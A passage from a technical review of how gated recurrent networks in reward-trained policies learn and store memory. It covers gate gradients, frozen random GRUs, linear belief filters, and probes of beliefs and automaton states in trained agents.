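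A successful edit shows only that the network's state is compatible with a code, and several codes may pass the same test. For example, the onion edit swaps a symbol by adding the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled for the position. It also worked in the largest networks, where edits using separate directions worked perfectly. Csordás and colleagues think it succeeds there because the gates of those networks also close in order, so position-dependent scaling can imitate the real pattern.

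Nobody has shown that policies trained by reward store memory this way. Csordás and colleagues note that an onion suits recalling items in order or in reverse, but not accessing an arbitrary item, and that their smallest networks learned no other solution. A small GRU trained on a task such as POPGym Arcade's Autoencode, where the agent must push items onto a stack and pop them off again, would be a natural place to look. More generally, a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a policy's memory lacks a fact, particularly if the network is small and its update gates close gradually.

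## How reward trains the gates, and what policies can do with untrained ones

The hand-built cells in the earlier sections open a gate at the cue and shut it in the corridor because someone chose their weights. Training has to find such weights, often from a very weak signal. Fan and colleagues see a circularity in the usual explanation of gated networks, that gates carry the training signal across long gaps. The network computes its gates from the current input and the previous state, much as it computes the rest of its memory, so the gates have to learn from a signal that has crossed the same gap.

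### The training signal at one gate

Training reduces a number called the loss, L. It works backwards from the end of a sequence to find how L changes with each earlier quantity. Let $\delta_t$ be the gradient of L with respect to the hidden state at step t. Differentiating the GRU update $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$ gives the signal at the update gate:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \delta_t \odot (\tilde h_t - h_{t-1}), \qquad \delta_t = J_{t+1}^\top\, \delta_{t+1}$$

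(Fan and colleagues use the reversed convention, so their version has the opposite sign.) The difference in brackets is how much a full write would change the unit's value. If the candidate equals the old value, the gate's setting has no effect and its gradient is zero. The second equation carries the gradient back one step at a time, so the other factor, $\delta_t$, has been multiplied by the step-to-step Jacobian J of every later step. If those Jacobians shrink the gradient, little of it gets from the final step to an early gate. The sigmoid then multiplies the remainder by z(1 − z), which is at most a quarter.

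An LSTM has the same problem. Its forget gate receives the gradient $\partial L/\partial c_t \odot c_{t-1}$, and its input gate receives $\partial L/\partial c_t \odot \tilde c_t$. The forget gate therefore gets no gradient while its cell is empty, so the cell has to store something before the gate can learn to keep it.

A gate that starts half open gets almost no gradient for learning to hold a memory across a long gap, and this is true at every step of the gap. Suppose a single GRU unit's gate starts half open at every step, the cue produces a candidate of 0.96, and n blank observations follow, each with a candidate of 0. If a larger final value would lower the loss, the gradient pushes the gate in the right direction at every step, toward open at the cue and toward closed on the blanks. But the gradient of the final value with respect to the gate has size 0.96 × 0.5ⁿ at each of those steps,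 which is about 0.0009 for 10 blanks and about 10⁻³⁰ for 100. The gradient for a late gate passes back through fewer steps, but it is just as small because the stored value has already faded by then.

### What changes when the signal comes from reward

In supervised training, δ at the last step comes from comparing the output with a correct label. A reward-trained policy has no label, so PPO and related algorithms multiply the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability by the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than the agent's forecast.

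Suppose the agent at the junction of Bakker's T-maze chooses only between the two turns, and the log-odds of going north are w·h. While w is small, each turn has a probability of about one half, so the forecast is 1.95, the average of the rewards for a correct turn (4) and a wrong one (−0.1). If the goal is to the north and the agent turns north, the advantage is 4 − 1.95 = 2.05, and the gradient pushes h up by 2.05 × 0.5 × w. If it turns south, the advantage is −2.05 and the push on h is the same. With two options and an accurate forecast, reward therefore trains the memory as precisely as a label would. With a forecast of 0, a correct turn would push h by 2w and a wrong one by 0.05w. The average push is unchanged, but it varies much more between episodes.

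The gradient on h is proportional to the readout weight w, so a gate gets no training signal through the readout if w is zero. The gradient on w is proportional to the value of h at the junction, so the readout can't learn to use the cue if the unit no longer holds it by then. Learning therefore depends on random initial weights that already let the unit retain some of the cue and the readout use some of it.

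Two further problems have no equivalent in supervised training. An agent that moves at random rarely reaches the end of a long corridor, so it sees few junctions to learn from. Also, only the choice of turn trains the memory of the cue, because both goals are worth the same and the correct forecast at the junction therefore does not depend on the cue.

### Short gaps can teach the gates to handle long ones

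Gate weights are the same at every step, so whatever a gate learns from one sequence applies to all others. Fan and colleagues therefore proposed that networks learn long memory from examples with short gaps, in which the signal reaches the gates almost intact. They tested this on a temporal XOR task, using supervised training rather than reward.

Each sequence contains two informative tokens from the same group, either {0, 1} or {2, 3}, and random filler tokens from 4 to 11. The network must classify each sequence by group and by whether the two tokens are equal, which makes four labels. In a "hard" sequence, the informative tokens are the first and last. In an "easy" sequence of the same length, both fall within the last ten positions. The GRUs and LSTMs had 10 hidden units. Fan and colleagues ran each setting 25 times, with five random starts on each of five data sets, and tested only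 on hard sequences.

When all the training sequences were hard, both kinds of network learned the task at short lengths but fell to about 50% accuracy on long ones. The last token always reveals the group, so a network that has forgotten the first token can still rule out two of the four labels and guess between the other two. When 20% of the training sequences were easy, GRUs and LSTMs kept an average accuracy of about 90% or more at every length tested. Ungated networks stayed near 50% even with 24 units, so the easy sequences helped only networks with gates to train.

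Fan and colleagues then restricted the easy sequences to group {2, 3}. Accuracy on that group stayed above about 90%. Accuracy on group {0, 1}, which the networks had seen only with long gaps, still reached roughly 70–85% on longer sequences. Swapping the groups gave a similar result. Both groups share filler tokens, so a gate that learns to stay shut on filler works for both. Each group also needs its own rules for writing its tokens and mapping them to labels, which may explain why the transfer was only partial.

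In a single GRU run on a two-label version of the task with 100 tokens, trained only on hard sequences, the largest recorded gradient fell by about nine orders of magnitude from the end of the sequence to the beginning, to about 10⁻¹². That is an average loss of about 19% per step. Training accuracy rose to about 70% while accuracy on new sequences stayed near chance, so the network was memorizing the training sequences. In another run, with 40% easy sequences, gradients of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ reached the early steps. Accuracy on new hard sequences stayed near chance until about epoch 55, then quickly rose to 100%.

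The gate traces also changed. In the successful run, the update gate fell on filler tokens and rose on informative ones, in the convention used here. In the failed run, the gate values for the two kinds of token did not clearly separate. Each trace averages over all ten units and all tokens of one kind, from a single run. Fan and colleagues say their measurements do not isolate a cause, and that changing the learned gates directly would be a better test.

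The examples also had to include some filler. When Fan and colleagues varied the size of the window that held the two informative tokens, intermediate sizes worked best. A very small window leaves little filler for training the gates to keep their content, and a very large one brings back the long gap.

The failure on hard sequences may be partly due to how the networks were initialized. Fan and colleagues drew the gate biases of their 10-unit networks from between −0.32 and 0.32, which puts the initial retention factor near one half. They did not follow the common practice of raising the forget gate's bias. Mamba, included for comparison, averaged above 80% on the two-label task when trained only on hard sequences. By the usual formula, its initial settings keep roughly 82% to 99.9% of the memory at each step. Fan and colleagues leave open why Mamba learned more reliably, but slow forgetting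 from the start is one plausible reason. A GRU or LSTM with high initial retention might need fewer easy examples.

### The same experiment with reward

A reward-trained version could use a 100-step corridor and normally show the cue on the first step. For one group of agents, 20% of training episodes would instead show it within the last ten steps. Both groups would walk the same 100 steps. The test would use only first-step cues, and the experimenter would record the gradient at the cue and the update gate on cue and corridor observations. A second pair of cues that never appears late would test for transfer. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran this comparison.

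An older study has a similar mix of short and long gaps. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained an agent with a 128-unit LSTM to reproduce time intervals. The agent sees a "Ready" flash, then a "Set" flash 10 to 100 frames later, and must wait the same length of time before looking at a target. It earns a reward if its wait is close enough to the interval. Training processed 100 frames at a time. In trials with intervals above 50 frames, the response comes more than 100 frames after the Ready flash, so the gradient from the response could not reach that flash. The shorter trials fitted inside the window, and the agent used the same gates for both.

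The LSTM agent reproduced the intervals almost perfectly, including lengths absent from training. Its cell state rose steadily after Ready and fell after Set, as a counter would. Deverett and colleagues also computed the reward-based losses over 10-step segments while still backpropagating through the memory for 100 steps. This did not hurt the LSTM agent, but it severely impaired an agent without recurrence.

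They also froze an LSTM at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. That agent learned the task as well as the one with the trained LSTM, so training the gate weights was unnecessary here. But the task is a weak test of memory, because the agent without recurrence also learned it, though less accurately. It moved its gaze along a fixed path after the Ready flash and used its position on the path to track elapsed time. A frozen-LSTM agent could have done the same.

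### Policies with a frozen GRU

Wang and colleagues tested frozen recurrent networks much more widely. Their agent passes each observation through a linear input layer into a GRU with 256 units. A "mixer", a linear layer with normalization and a simple nonlinearity, follows each recurrent layer, and the readout comes last. In the frozen version, the GRU keeps its random initial weights, and reward trains everything else. This leaves 43% of the parameters trainable for the control tasks, which use PPO, and 30% for the other two sets of tasks, which use a form of Q-learning.

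In the one-bit recall task, the frozen and trained GRUs both succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps. The frozen linear unit did so at up to 256 steps, and the trained one at up to 512. The table gives average returns on the larger sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU | Share kept | Trained linear unit | Frozen linear unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 POPGym tasks | 0.435 | 0.386 | 89% | 0.458 | 0.464 |
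| 7 control tasks with positions or velocities hidden | 842.8 | 772.9 | 92% | 831.9 | 791.8 |
| 4 games played from pixels | 0.676 | 0.643 | 95% | 0.624 | 0.694 |

POPGym is a benchmark of small memory tasks. A share of return can be misleading there, because some returns are negative, but the network without memory averaged about zero, so measuring from its score gives almost the same 89%. Seven of the 18 tasks say little about memory, since the trained GRU beat the memoryless network by less than 0.1 on them. On the other 11, the frozen GRU kept about 91% of the trained GRU's advantage. (The memoryless network had a learning rate 100 times lower than the frozen ones, so it may be undertrained.)

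Two tasks account for more than half of the score the GRU loses on POPGym when it is frozen. On the hardest version of a pole-balancing task with hidden velocities, the frozen GRU scored 0.70 and the trained one 1.00. On the medium version of a task that requires remembering the first item shown, the frozen GRU scored 0.40 and the trained one 0.66. The frozen GRU's standard deviation on this second task was 0.59 across ten runs, so apparently only some of the random networks provided a usable memory.

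Part of the frozen-GRU policies' performance came from training the layers around the GRU. Training the mixers instead of freezing them raised the POPGym average from 0.341 to 0.386 with the frozen GRU, and from 0.392 to 0.464 with the frozen linear unit. On the pixel games, the vision layers also learned from gradients that passed through the frozen GRU.

Training can still change the gate values of a GRU whose weights are frozen, because the gates also depend on the input features, and the layer that produces those features still learns. Suppose the 256 frozen weights from the input features to one update gate are each +1/16 or −1/16. If training shifts every feature by 0.43 in the direction that lowers the input to the gate's sigmoid, that input falls by 256 × 0.43 / 16, or about 6.9. A gate that started at 0.5 would fall to about 0.001, which gives the stored value a half-life of several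 hundred steps. The same features also feed the reset gate and the candidate, so training cannot set all of these values independently, but it still has a lot of freedom to adjust them.

Analysis by Can and colleagues suggests that something of this kind happened in the recall task. In a large random GRU at rest, with half-open gates and ordinary weights, the slowest mode keeps 75% of its value per step, which leaves about 10⁻¹⁶ of a cue after 128 steps. The trained input layer may have closed some gates, or the random weights may have formed a latch. Wang and colleagues compare scores and do not measure gates, so their results can't show which explanation is right. They do show that a policy can have a long memory without reward changing the GRU's own weights.

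### Tasks on which frozen networks failed

In some earlier experiments, however, frozen networks did much worse than trained ones. Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj (2023), in *Characterizing neural activity in cognitively inspired RL agents*, trained agents on three counting tasks with A2C, an older relative of PPO. In the main task, the agent moves along a track, sees up to 14 towers on each side, and at the end must turn towards the side that had more. A correct turn earns 10. After 100,000 episodes, a trained 180-unit GRU averaged 9.98 and a trained ungated network averaged 4.5, about what guessing would earn. The frozen GRU averaged −14.5 and the frozen ungated network −21.

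Memory failure alone cannot explain these low scores. Walking to the end requires no memory of the towers, and an agent that did so and then guessed would score about 5, but the frozen agents often did not reach the end.

One likely reason is that Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues' frozen agents had neither a trained input layer that could change the gate values nor a nonlinear readout that could decode the memory, while Wang and colleagues' agents had both. The frozen agents are listed with 724 trainable parameters, exactly the number in one linear layer from 180 units to four actions, and their observations went straight into the GRU. The algorithms and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't identify which difference mattered.

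The same study also tested a memory with fixed, calculated weights, designed so that different units respond to different counts. With the same 724 trainable parameters, that agent scored a perfect 10, so a linear readout can be enough. The random GRU did worse because its code for the towers did not suit a linear readout.

### A random network as the control for gate readings

Since a random network can support a good policy, its gates and units can also look meaningful. Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues found units in trained GRUs whose activity depended on the difference between the two tower counts. Frozen GRUs had such units too, but with weaker tuning. Without the frozen networks for comparison, all of the tuning in the trained ones would have seemed to come from training.

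Random gates can produce the pattern of a hand-built memory by chance. For example, a layer of 256 update gates could receive Bakker's observation codes through input weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, with no biases or recurrent input. About six of the gates (2.5%) would be above 0.7 on the cue 011 and below 0.3 on the corridor code 101. A researcher who searched the layer for units that "write at the cue and hold in the corridor" would find several before any training.

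The size of this effect depends on the starting weights. Fan and colleagues' rule would draw a 256-unit layer's weights from between −1/16 and 1/16, and the layer's gates would all stay close to one half on every observation. The control network therefore has to use the same initialization rule as the trained one, including any special biases.

1. Record the observations from a set of the trained policy's episodes.
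2. Create many networks with the same architecture and starting rule, for example 99.
3. Feed each one the recorded observations, so that every network receives the same inputs.
4. Compute the same statistic in every network, such as the average update gate at cues minus its average in the corridor, or the same difference for the most selective unit.
5. Compare the trained network's value with the spread of the random ones. If it exceeds all 99, the chance of that under the hypothesis that training made no difference is 1 in 100.

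*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this kind of test for interpretability methods in general. Applied to probes, the test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the effect sizes in standard analyses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes a related argument about sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into simpler features. A random network can preserve or amplify structure already in its input, and researchers may mistake that structure for something the network learned.

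Training can also lower a probe's score. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), probes were worse at identifying which words had occurred nearby from every trained LSTM than from untrained ones, although they were better at identifying grammatical categories from the trained networks. Those networks were trained on language tasks, not by reward. A policy trained by reward might likewise discard observations that don't affect its actions, so a probe recovering them better from a random network doesn't show that training failed.

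A policy with a frozen, random GRU and trained surrounding layers, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, makes a useful second control. It shows how well a trained input layer can use random gates. If its gates separate cues from corridors as clearly as those of a fully trained policy, the separation doesn't depend on training the GRU's own weights.

### What a memory without gates can do in theory

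A linear recurrent unit did about as well as the GRU in Wang and colleagues' experiments, even though it has no state-dependent gates. Zhao and colleagues explain this by examining when an exact belief update is linear.

By Bayes' rule, the new belief in state i is proportional to the probability of the current observation in state i, multiplied by the total belief that flows into i from all previous states. In logarithms, with $w_k(i)$ as the unnormalized log-belief at step k,

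$$w_k(i) = \log P(y_k \mid i) + \log \sum_j T_{ij}\, e^{w_{k-1}(j)}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state j to state i. The logarithm of a sum makes this nonlinear. But if the environment is deterministic and only one state j leads to i, the sum has a single term and the logarithm cancels the exponential. The update becomes $w_k(i) = \log P(y_k \mid i) + w_{k-1}(j)$, so the memory moves the old values to their new places and adds the evidence from the new observation.

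The T-maze is a simple case because the hidden layout never changes. Suppose the road sign is right 90% of the time and the agent reads it three times, seeing north, north and south. Starting from even odds, each north reading adds ln 9, about 2.2, to the log-odds of a northern goal, and each south reading subtracts it. The total is 2.2, a belief of 90%. A corridor observation is equally likely under both layouts, so it adds nothing. The memory needs no gate to protect the cue, because the layer that encodes the observations already gives uninformative ones a weight of zero.

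If the hidden state being tracked sometimes departs from its usual path, old evidence has to be discounted. Zhao and colleagues propose an update that weights the old log-beliefs by 1 − δ and the new evidence by δ, like a GRU whose update gates all have the constant value δ. They prove that the probability of choosing the wrong state goes to zero as departures become rarer, provided δ also shrinks, but more slowly than the departure probability ε. If δ is proportional to 1/ln(1/ε) with a small enough constant, the error probability shrinks at the same rate as that of the best possible nonlinear filter.

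In the two-state example, observations are 90% reliable and δ is set to 0.7/ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, δ is 0.15 and the memory's half-life is about four steps. For ε = 0.0001, the half-life is about nine steps. The memory can be this short even though the environment departs from its pattern only once in 10,000 steps, because a few recent observations are enough to identify the state. Setting δ to 0, which never forgets, or to 1, which keeps nothing, left an error that did not vanish.

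When actions determine how the hidden state moves, the linear update must depend on the action. The theory then requires some control by the input but none by the memory's own content. The guarantees cover environments with deterministic or nearly deterministic transitions. In the two-state example with ε = 0.5, the past carries no information, so memory doesn't help. Between these cases, the exact update is nonlinear, and the theory doesn't establish how much a linear memory loses.

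Zhao and colleagues also trained PPO agents on a small game in which the agent moves around a ring of 12 positions, sometimes slips or overshoots, and sees only which of four beacons is strongest. With the constructed linear filter as a fixed memory, the agent quickly reached a high return. The exact nonlinear filter gave the best returns, but only when its log-beliefs were normalized into probabilities. Without normalization, the log-beliefs became increasingly negative, and training was slow and unstable. A learned version of the linear filter with 12 memory values matched an S5 layer with 256. The comparison includes no GRU or LSTM, so it doesn't show whether state-dependent gates would have improved on the linear filter.

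## What the hidden state comes to represent

Wijmans and colleagues trained their blind agent only to reach a goal, yet a decoder could draw part of a floor plan from its memory. A reward does not specify what a policy should store, so researchers compare trained memories with candidates suggested by theory. One candidate is the belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the environment. Another is the actual state, in tasks where the history determines it exactly. A third is the gradient of the value function, which measures how much future reward would change if the state shifted slightly.

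### The belief and how to update it

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, tested agents on the Tiger problem, a classic partially observable task. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a treasure. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the treasure's door gives +10. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1 and sometimes indicates the wrong door.

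Zhao and colleagues wrote the belief update in logarithms. In ordinary probabilities, for a belief b over states s, an action a and a new observation o', it is:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'') \sum_s T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

T is the probability of moving from one state to another, and O is the probability of an observation in a state. The inner sum is the prediction step, before the agent takes the observation into account, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

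Suppose listening indicates the correct door 80% of the time, and the tiger is equally likely to start behind either door. The table gives the belief that the tiger is on the left, first for a tiger that stays put and then for one that has a 10% chance of switching doors between listens.

| The agent hears | Tiger stays put | Tiger may switch |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| left | 80% | 80% |
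| left | 94% | 92% |
| right | 80% | 56% |

If the tiger can move, the prediction step before the second "left" lowers the belief that it is on the left from 80% to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The observation then gives weights of 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 for left and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 for right, so the updated belief in left is 0.592 / 0.644, or 92%.

If p is the belief that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door earns 110p − 100 on average, which is a loss of 12 when p is 80% and a gain of 3.5 when p is 94%. The agent needs only p to work this out, not the sequence of sounds. In general, the best achievable future reward depends on the history only through the belief, so theorists call the belief a sufficient statistic.

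The moving tiger also shows where a linear memory falls short. Let m = 2p − 1, which runs from −1 (certainly right) to 1 (certainly left), and let e be 0.6 for hearing "left" and −0.6 for "right". The update becomes

$$m' = \frac{0.8\,m + e}{1 + 0.8\,m\,e}$$

The numerator is a leaking unit with a retention factor of 0.8. The denominator gives an observation more weight when it contradicts the memory. At a belief of 92%, 0.8m is 0.67. Another "left" raises it to 0.91, but a "right" lowers it to 0.12. A GRU can adjust the size of a write to what it already stores, through its gates and candidate value, but a linear unit cannot.

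### Information about beliefs in networks trained by reward

The belief update computes a new belief from the old belief, the last action and the new observation. A recurrent network computes its new hidden state from the old one and the same action and observation, so it could learn the belief update. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst tested whether networks learn it when trained by reward. They used recurrent Q-learning to compare five gated cells: the LSTM, the GRU, the minimal gated unit (MGU) and two cells designed to have two stable states (BRC and nBRC). Each network had two recurrent layers of 32 units.

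The tasks included T-mazes with corridors of 50 and 100 steps, and a 50-step maze in which 30% of moves went in a random direction. In Mountain Hike, the agent climbed towards a summit and observed only a noisy measure of its altitude. A harder version also hid which way the agent was facing.

They measured the mutual information between hidden state and belief, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. To estimate it, they trained a separate network T to give high scores to a hidden state and belief from the same moment and low scores to randomly matched pairs:

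$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same moment}}\big[T(h,b)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\big[e^{T(h,b)}\big]$$

With unlimited data, this expression is a lower bound on the true mutual information, and T is trained to maximize that bound. The exact belief is intractable for Mountain Hike, so a set of sampled states represents it.

Mutual information and return rose together during training. The table gives the linear correlation between the two.

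| Task | All five cells | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| T-maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Mountain Hike, hidden direction | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The LSTM performed poorly in all the T-mazes, and its hidden state had less mutual information with the belief there than those of the best cells. However, the correlations between mutual information and return pool measurements from different stages of training. Anything that improves with training will correlate with return, so these correlations do not show that the agents act on the belief.

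In the 50-step maze, the best networks reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67 for 102 equally likely states (51 positions in two layouts). No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return. But most of those bits concern position. A network that tracked its position exactly but forgot the cue would have 5.67 bits and still have to guess at the junction, while one that held only the cue and the current observation would have about 1.3 bits and could always turn correctly.

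Q-learning encourages the network to track position. The agent discounts future reward by 2% per step, so the correct value rises from about 1.46 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst note that estimating these values generally takes richer information than choosing the best action, so a network trained only to choose actions might store less. A leaking unit can also encode position by accident, because its stored value shrinks a little at each step.

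To test whether the networks also store irrelevant information, the experiments included state variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, along with noisy observations of them. During training, the GRU's mutual information with the belief about these variables fell, while its mutual information with the relevant belief rose. Both kept changing long after the GRU had reached the optimal policy. The other cells generally did the same, except the BRC in the T-maze, which did not discard the irrelevant information and earned a low return with four irrelevant variables.

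During training, the GRU's information about the belief also rose for histories produced by partly or fully random actions, although it was lower the more random the actions were. The memory therefore also works on paths that the trained agent does not prefer.

### Networks that predict reward without acting

A network can predict reward correctly without storing the whole belief. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues trained GRUs to predict future reward in tasks modelled on mouse experiments. The networks chose no actions, so they are not policies.

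In each trial an odour appears, and a reward follows 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, 10% of trials have no reward and nothing signals its absence, so the belief that a reward is still coming falls as time passes without one. This belief starts at 90% and drops to 82% (0.45 / 0.55) by the time half of the rewarded trials would have delivered their reward. The full belief covers 25 states, which also record the time elapsed.

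Training 50-unit GRUs made their memory more like beliefs. In the task version with missing rewards, a linear readout explained 67% of the variance of the beliefs after training, up from 41% before. In the version where every trial was rewarded, it explained 61%, up from 38%. The readout explained this much before training because a fitted readout can also use a random network's memory. When their starting weights were suitably scaled, random GRUs with a trained linear readout predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained GRUs.

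Trained and untrained networks differed in how long their memory responded to each event. Hennig and colleagues measured this by running each network without further input after an odour or a reward and counting the steps it took to return to rest. The belief takes about 15 steps of 0.2 seconds to return to its resting value after an odour, and about 10 after a reward. Every trained 50-unit GRU also responded longer to odours than to rewards. The best random networks took around 200 steps in both cases.

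GRUs with only two units also learned to predict reward accurately, but a linear readout recovered much less of the belief from them. In this task, the value is a weighted sum of the 25 belief probabilities, so the network does not have to distinguish between the many beliefs that have the same value. Hennig and colleagues used GRUs because ungated networks were harder to train to convergence, they suspect because of vanishing gradients.

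### Comparing hidden states and beliefs in both directions

A hidden state can contain the belief along with other information. Suppose the tiger stays put and the agent hears "left, right" in one episode and "right, left" in another. The belief is 50% in both, but a network that retains the order has two different hidden states. A decoder can map both states to 50%, but the belief alone is not enough to recover which state it came from.

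*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tests this on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of paying out. An optimal agent needs only the number of successes and failures for each option. The test maps the network's states to the optimal agent's states and back, and checks whether each mapped state leads to the same behaviour and the same next state. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst summarize the result as a close match in both directions. Kuo and colleagues conclude from it that the two are not equivalent, because several of the network's states can correspond to one optimal state.

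Kuo and colleagues applied the same kind of test to more tasks. Recurrent agents trained only by reward earned near-optimal returns on the bandits and the easier Tiger tasks, but mapping beliefs to their hidden states still gave large errors. Mapping hidden states to beliefs gave a low error on the simplest bandit even for an untrained recurrent layer, because the layer kept a redundant record of the history from which a flexible decoder could compute the belief.

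They then trained the memory to predict the next observation and reward, and passed it to the policy through a narrow layer. That layer came closest to the belief in both directions. A narrow layer in the reward-only agents did not come as close, so the layer's size does not explain the result. On the hardest Tiger task, and on a bandit in which one option reveals which of the others gives the highest reward, only the agents trained to predict approached the optimal return. Training on reward alone can therefore produce near-optimal behaviour with a memory that keeps more of the history than necessary.

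### The task's own state

In the T-maze without random moves, the agent's history determines its position and the goal's location, so the belief puts all its probability on one state. Tasks like this show whether a policy can compute and store a known function of its history when the state is not uncertain.

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) built many tasks from finite automata, which move from state to state as they read symbols. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state. It earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an "accepting" state and 0 otherwise.

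Because the rules are known, Allchin could compute the best possible success rate exactly. Let V(q, r) be the chance of success from state q with r steps left, c the probability that the agent controls a step, and δ(q, a) the state that follows q after symbol a. V(q, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for others, and

$$V(q, r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-c)\,\operatorname{average}_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1)$$

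In the parity task, for example, the agent must end with an even number of 1s. At the last step, it chooses the symbol half of the time and can then always win. The other half of the time, the symbol is random and wins half of the time. The best success rate is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 whether the parity so far is even or odd, so earlier choices make no difference. Random play wins 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the optimum. To do better, the agent has to know the parity at the last step.

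Allchin trained GRU policies with 128 units and fitted a linear probe to predict the automaton's state. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. As a check on capacity, a GRU trained with supervision predicted the state with an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So any lower accuracy in a GRU trained with reward is a failure of learning rather than capacity.

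The table gives reward as a share of the optimum, averaged over five training runs. Besides parity, it covers a task with three states, in which the symbols form a binary number that must be divisible by 3. The policies trained with either A2C or PPO. One credit rule assigns the final outcome equally to every action, and the other discounts it for earlier actions.

| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: reward | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
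|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | | 0.48 | |
| A2C, equal credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, equal credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

A2C mostly did no better than random play, and its probe was near chance. PPO recovered part of the state. A policy that also had the true state as a training target reached probe gaps of 0.28 and 0.36, and PPO with equal credit nearly matched it on the three-state task. With five times as much training, A2C also reached 0.95 of the optimal reward and a probe gap of 0.34 on that task, but it made no progress on parity. As the divisor grew from 3 to 11, PPO's reward fell from 0.94 to 0.46 of the optimum, and it recovered only 31% as much of the state as the policy trained with the true state as a target.

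### Automata that never forget

Parity is a permutation automaton, in which no symbol sends two states to the same next state. A 1 swaps "even" and "odd", and a 0 leaves them alone, so the state depends on every symbol since the start. An automaton that tracks only whether the last symbol was a 0 also has two states, but each symbol sends both of them to the same next state, so earlier symbols have no effect.

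A policy can follow the second automaton by overwriting its memory at every step. To track parity, it has to modify the value it already holds, as the hand-built GRU unit does when it flips its sign at a rune. That unit would track parity if it started from a nonzero value and flipped its sign at every 1.

Allchin generated 153 new automata with 3 to 7 states and trained five GRU policies on each with PPO. A policy counted as having learned the state if the probe closed at least half the gap between always guessing the most common state and predicting the state perfectly.

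| Outcome | Permutation automata | Other automata |
|---|---|---|
| State not learned | 86 | 20 |
| State learned, reward below 85% of the optimum | 8 | 13 |
| State learned, reward at least 85% of the optimum | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 103 | 50 |

The probe failed on 83% of the permutation automata and 40% of the others. A nonlinear probe also failed on 103 of the 106 automata where the first probe failed, so a poor choice of probe is not the main cause. LSTMs were trained on 33 of the automata, and they failed on 22 of the 24 where the GRU had failed. Allchin oversampled the kinds of automaton expected to be hard, so these rates do not describe tasks in general. Seven automata derived from real business and medical process logs were not permutation automata, and policies learned all of them.

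A plausible cause is that the reward carries little information about early actions. In parity, a single random symbol after an action makes both final outcomes equally likely. If the agent's later choices do not respond to what happened in between, an action influences the reward only if the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, the chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, about 0.1%. An agent can escape this limit by responding to later symbols, but it first has to learn to do so. Allchin presents this as a possible explanation, not a proof that learning must fail.

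### Reward without the state, and the state without reward

Policies rarely earned high reward when the probe could not recover the automaton's state. Across the 106 automata where the probe failed, only two policies earned at least 85% of the optimal reward, averaged over their runs, and the median was 48%.

Policies more often stored the state but still performed poorly. On a task where the symbols must end in 1000, the probe gap was 0.62, but the policy earned only 41% of the optimal reward.

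Allchin tested whether policies use the state they store by pushing the hidden state along the direction that the probe associated with a different automaton state, then checking whether the policy switched to the action for that state. Seven policies trained with an added loss on the state switched as predicted in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for random pushes of the same size. For five policies trained by reward alone on a task that requires the symbols to end in 101, the rates were 4–47%, compared with 4–7% for random pushes. Three of these five clearly used the decoded direction, and the other two were no more sensitive to it than to a random one.

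More informative observations made the state easier to learn. In the task of reaching a multiple of 5, Allchin added an observation that identified the true state 10% of the time and was random noise otherwise. This raised reward from 0.50 to 0.90 of the optimum, and the probe gap from 0.14 to 0.38. Training the network to predict the extra observation raised these figures further, to 0.93 and 0.47. The prediction training also improved reward on much longer sequences, from 0.61 to 0.80. The baseline without useful observations comes from only three runs and varied widely, but the improvement is much larger than that variation.

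It also helped to give the agent an action that leaves the automaton in its current state, which raised reward to 0.89 and the probe gap to 0.27. The agent can then stay in a good state once it reaches one, so its choices affect the outcome for longer.

### The gradient of the value function

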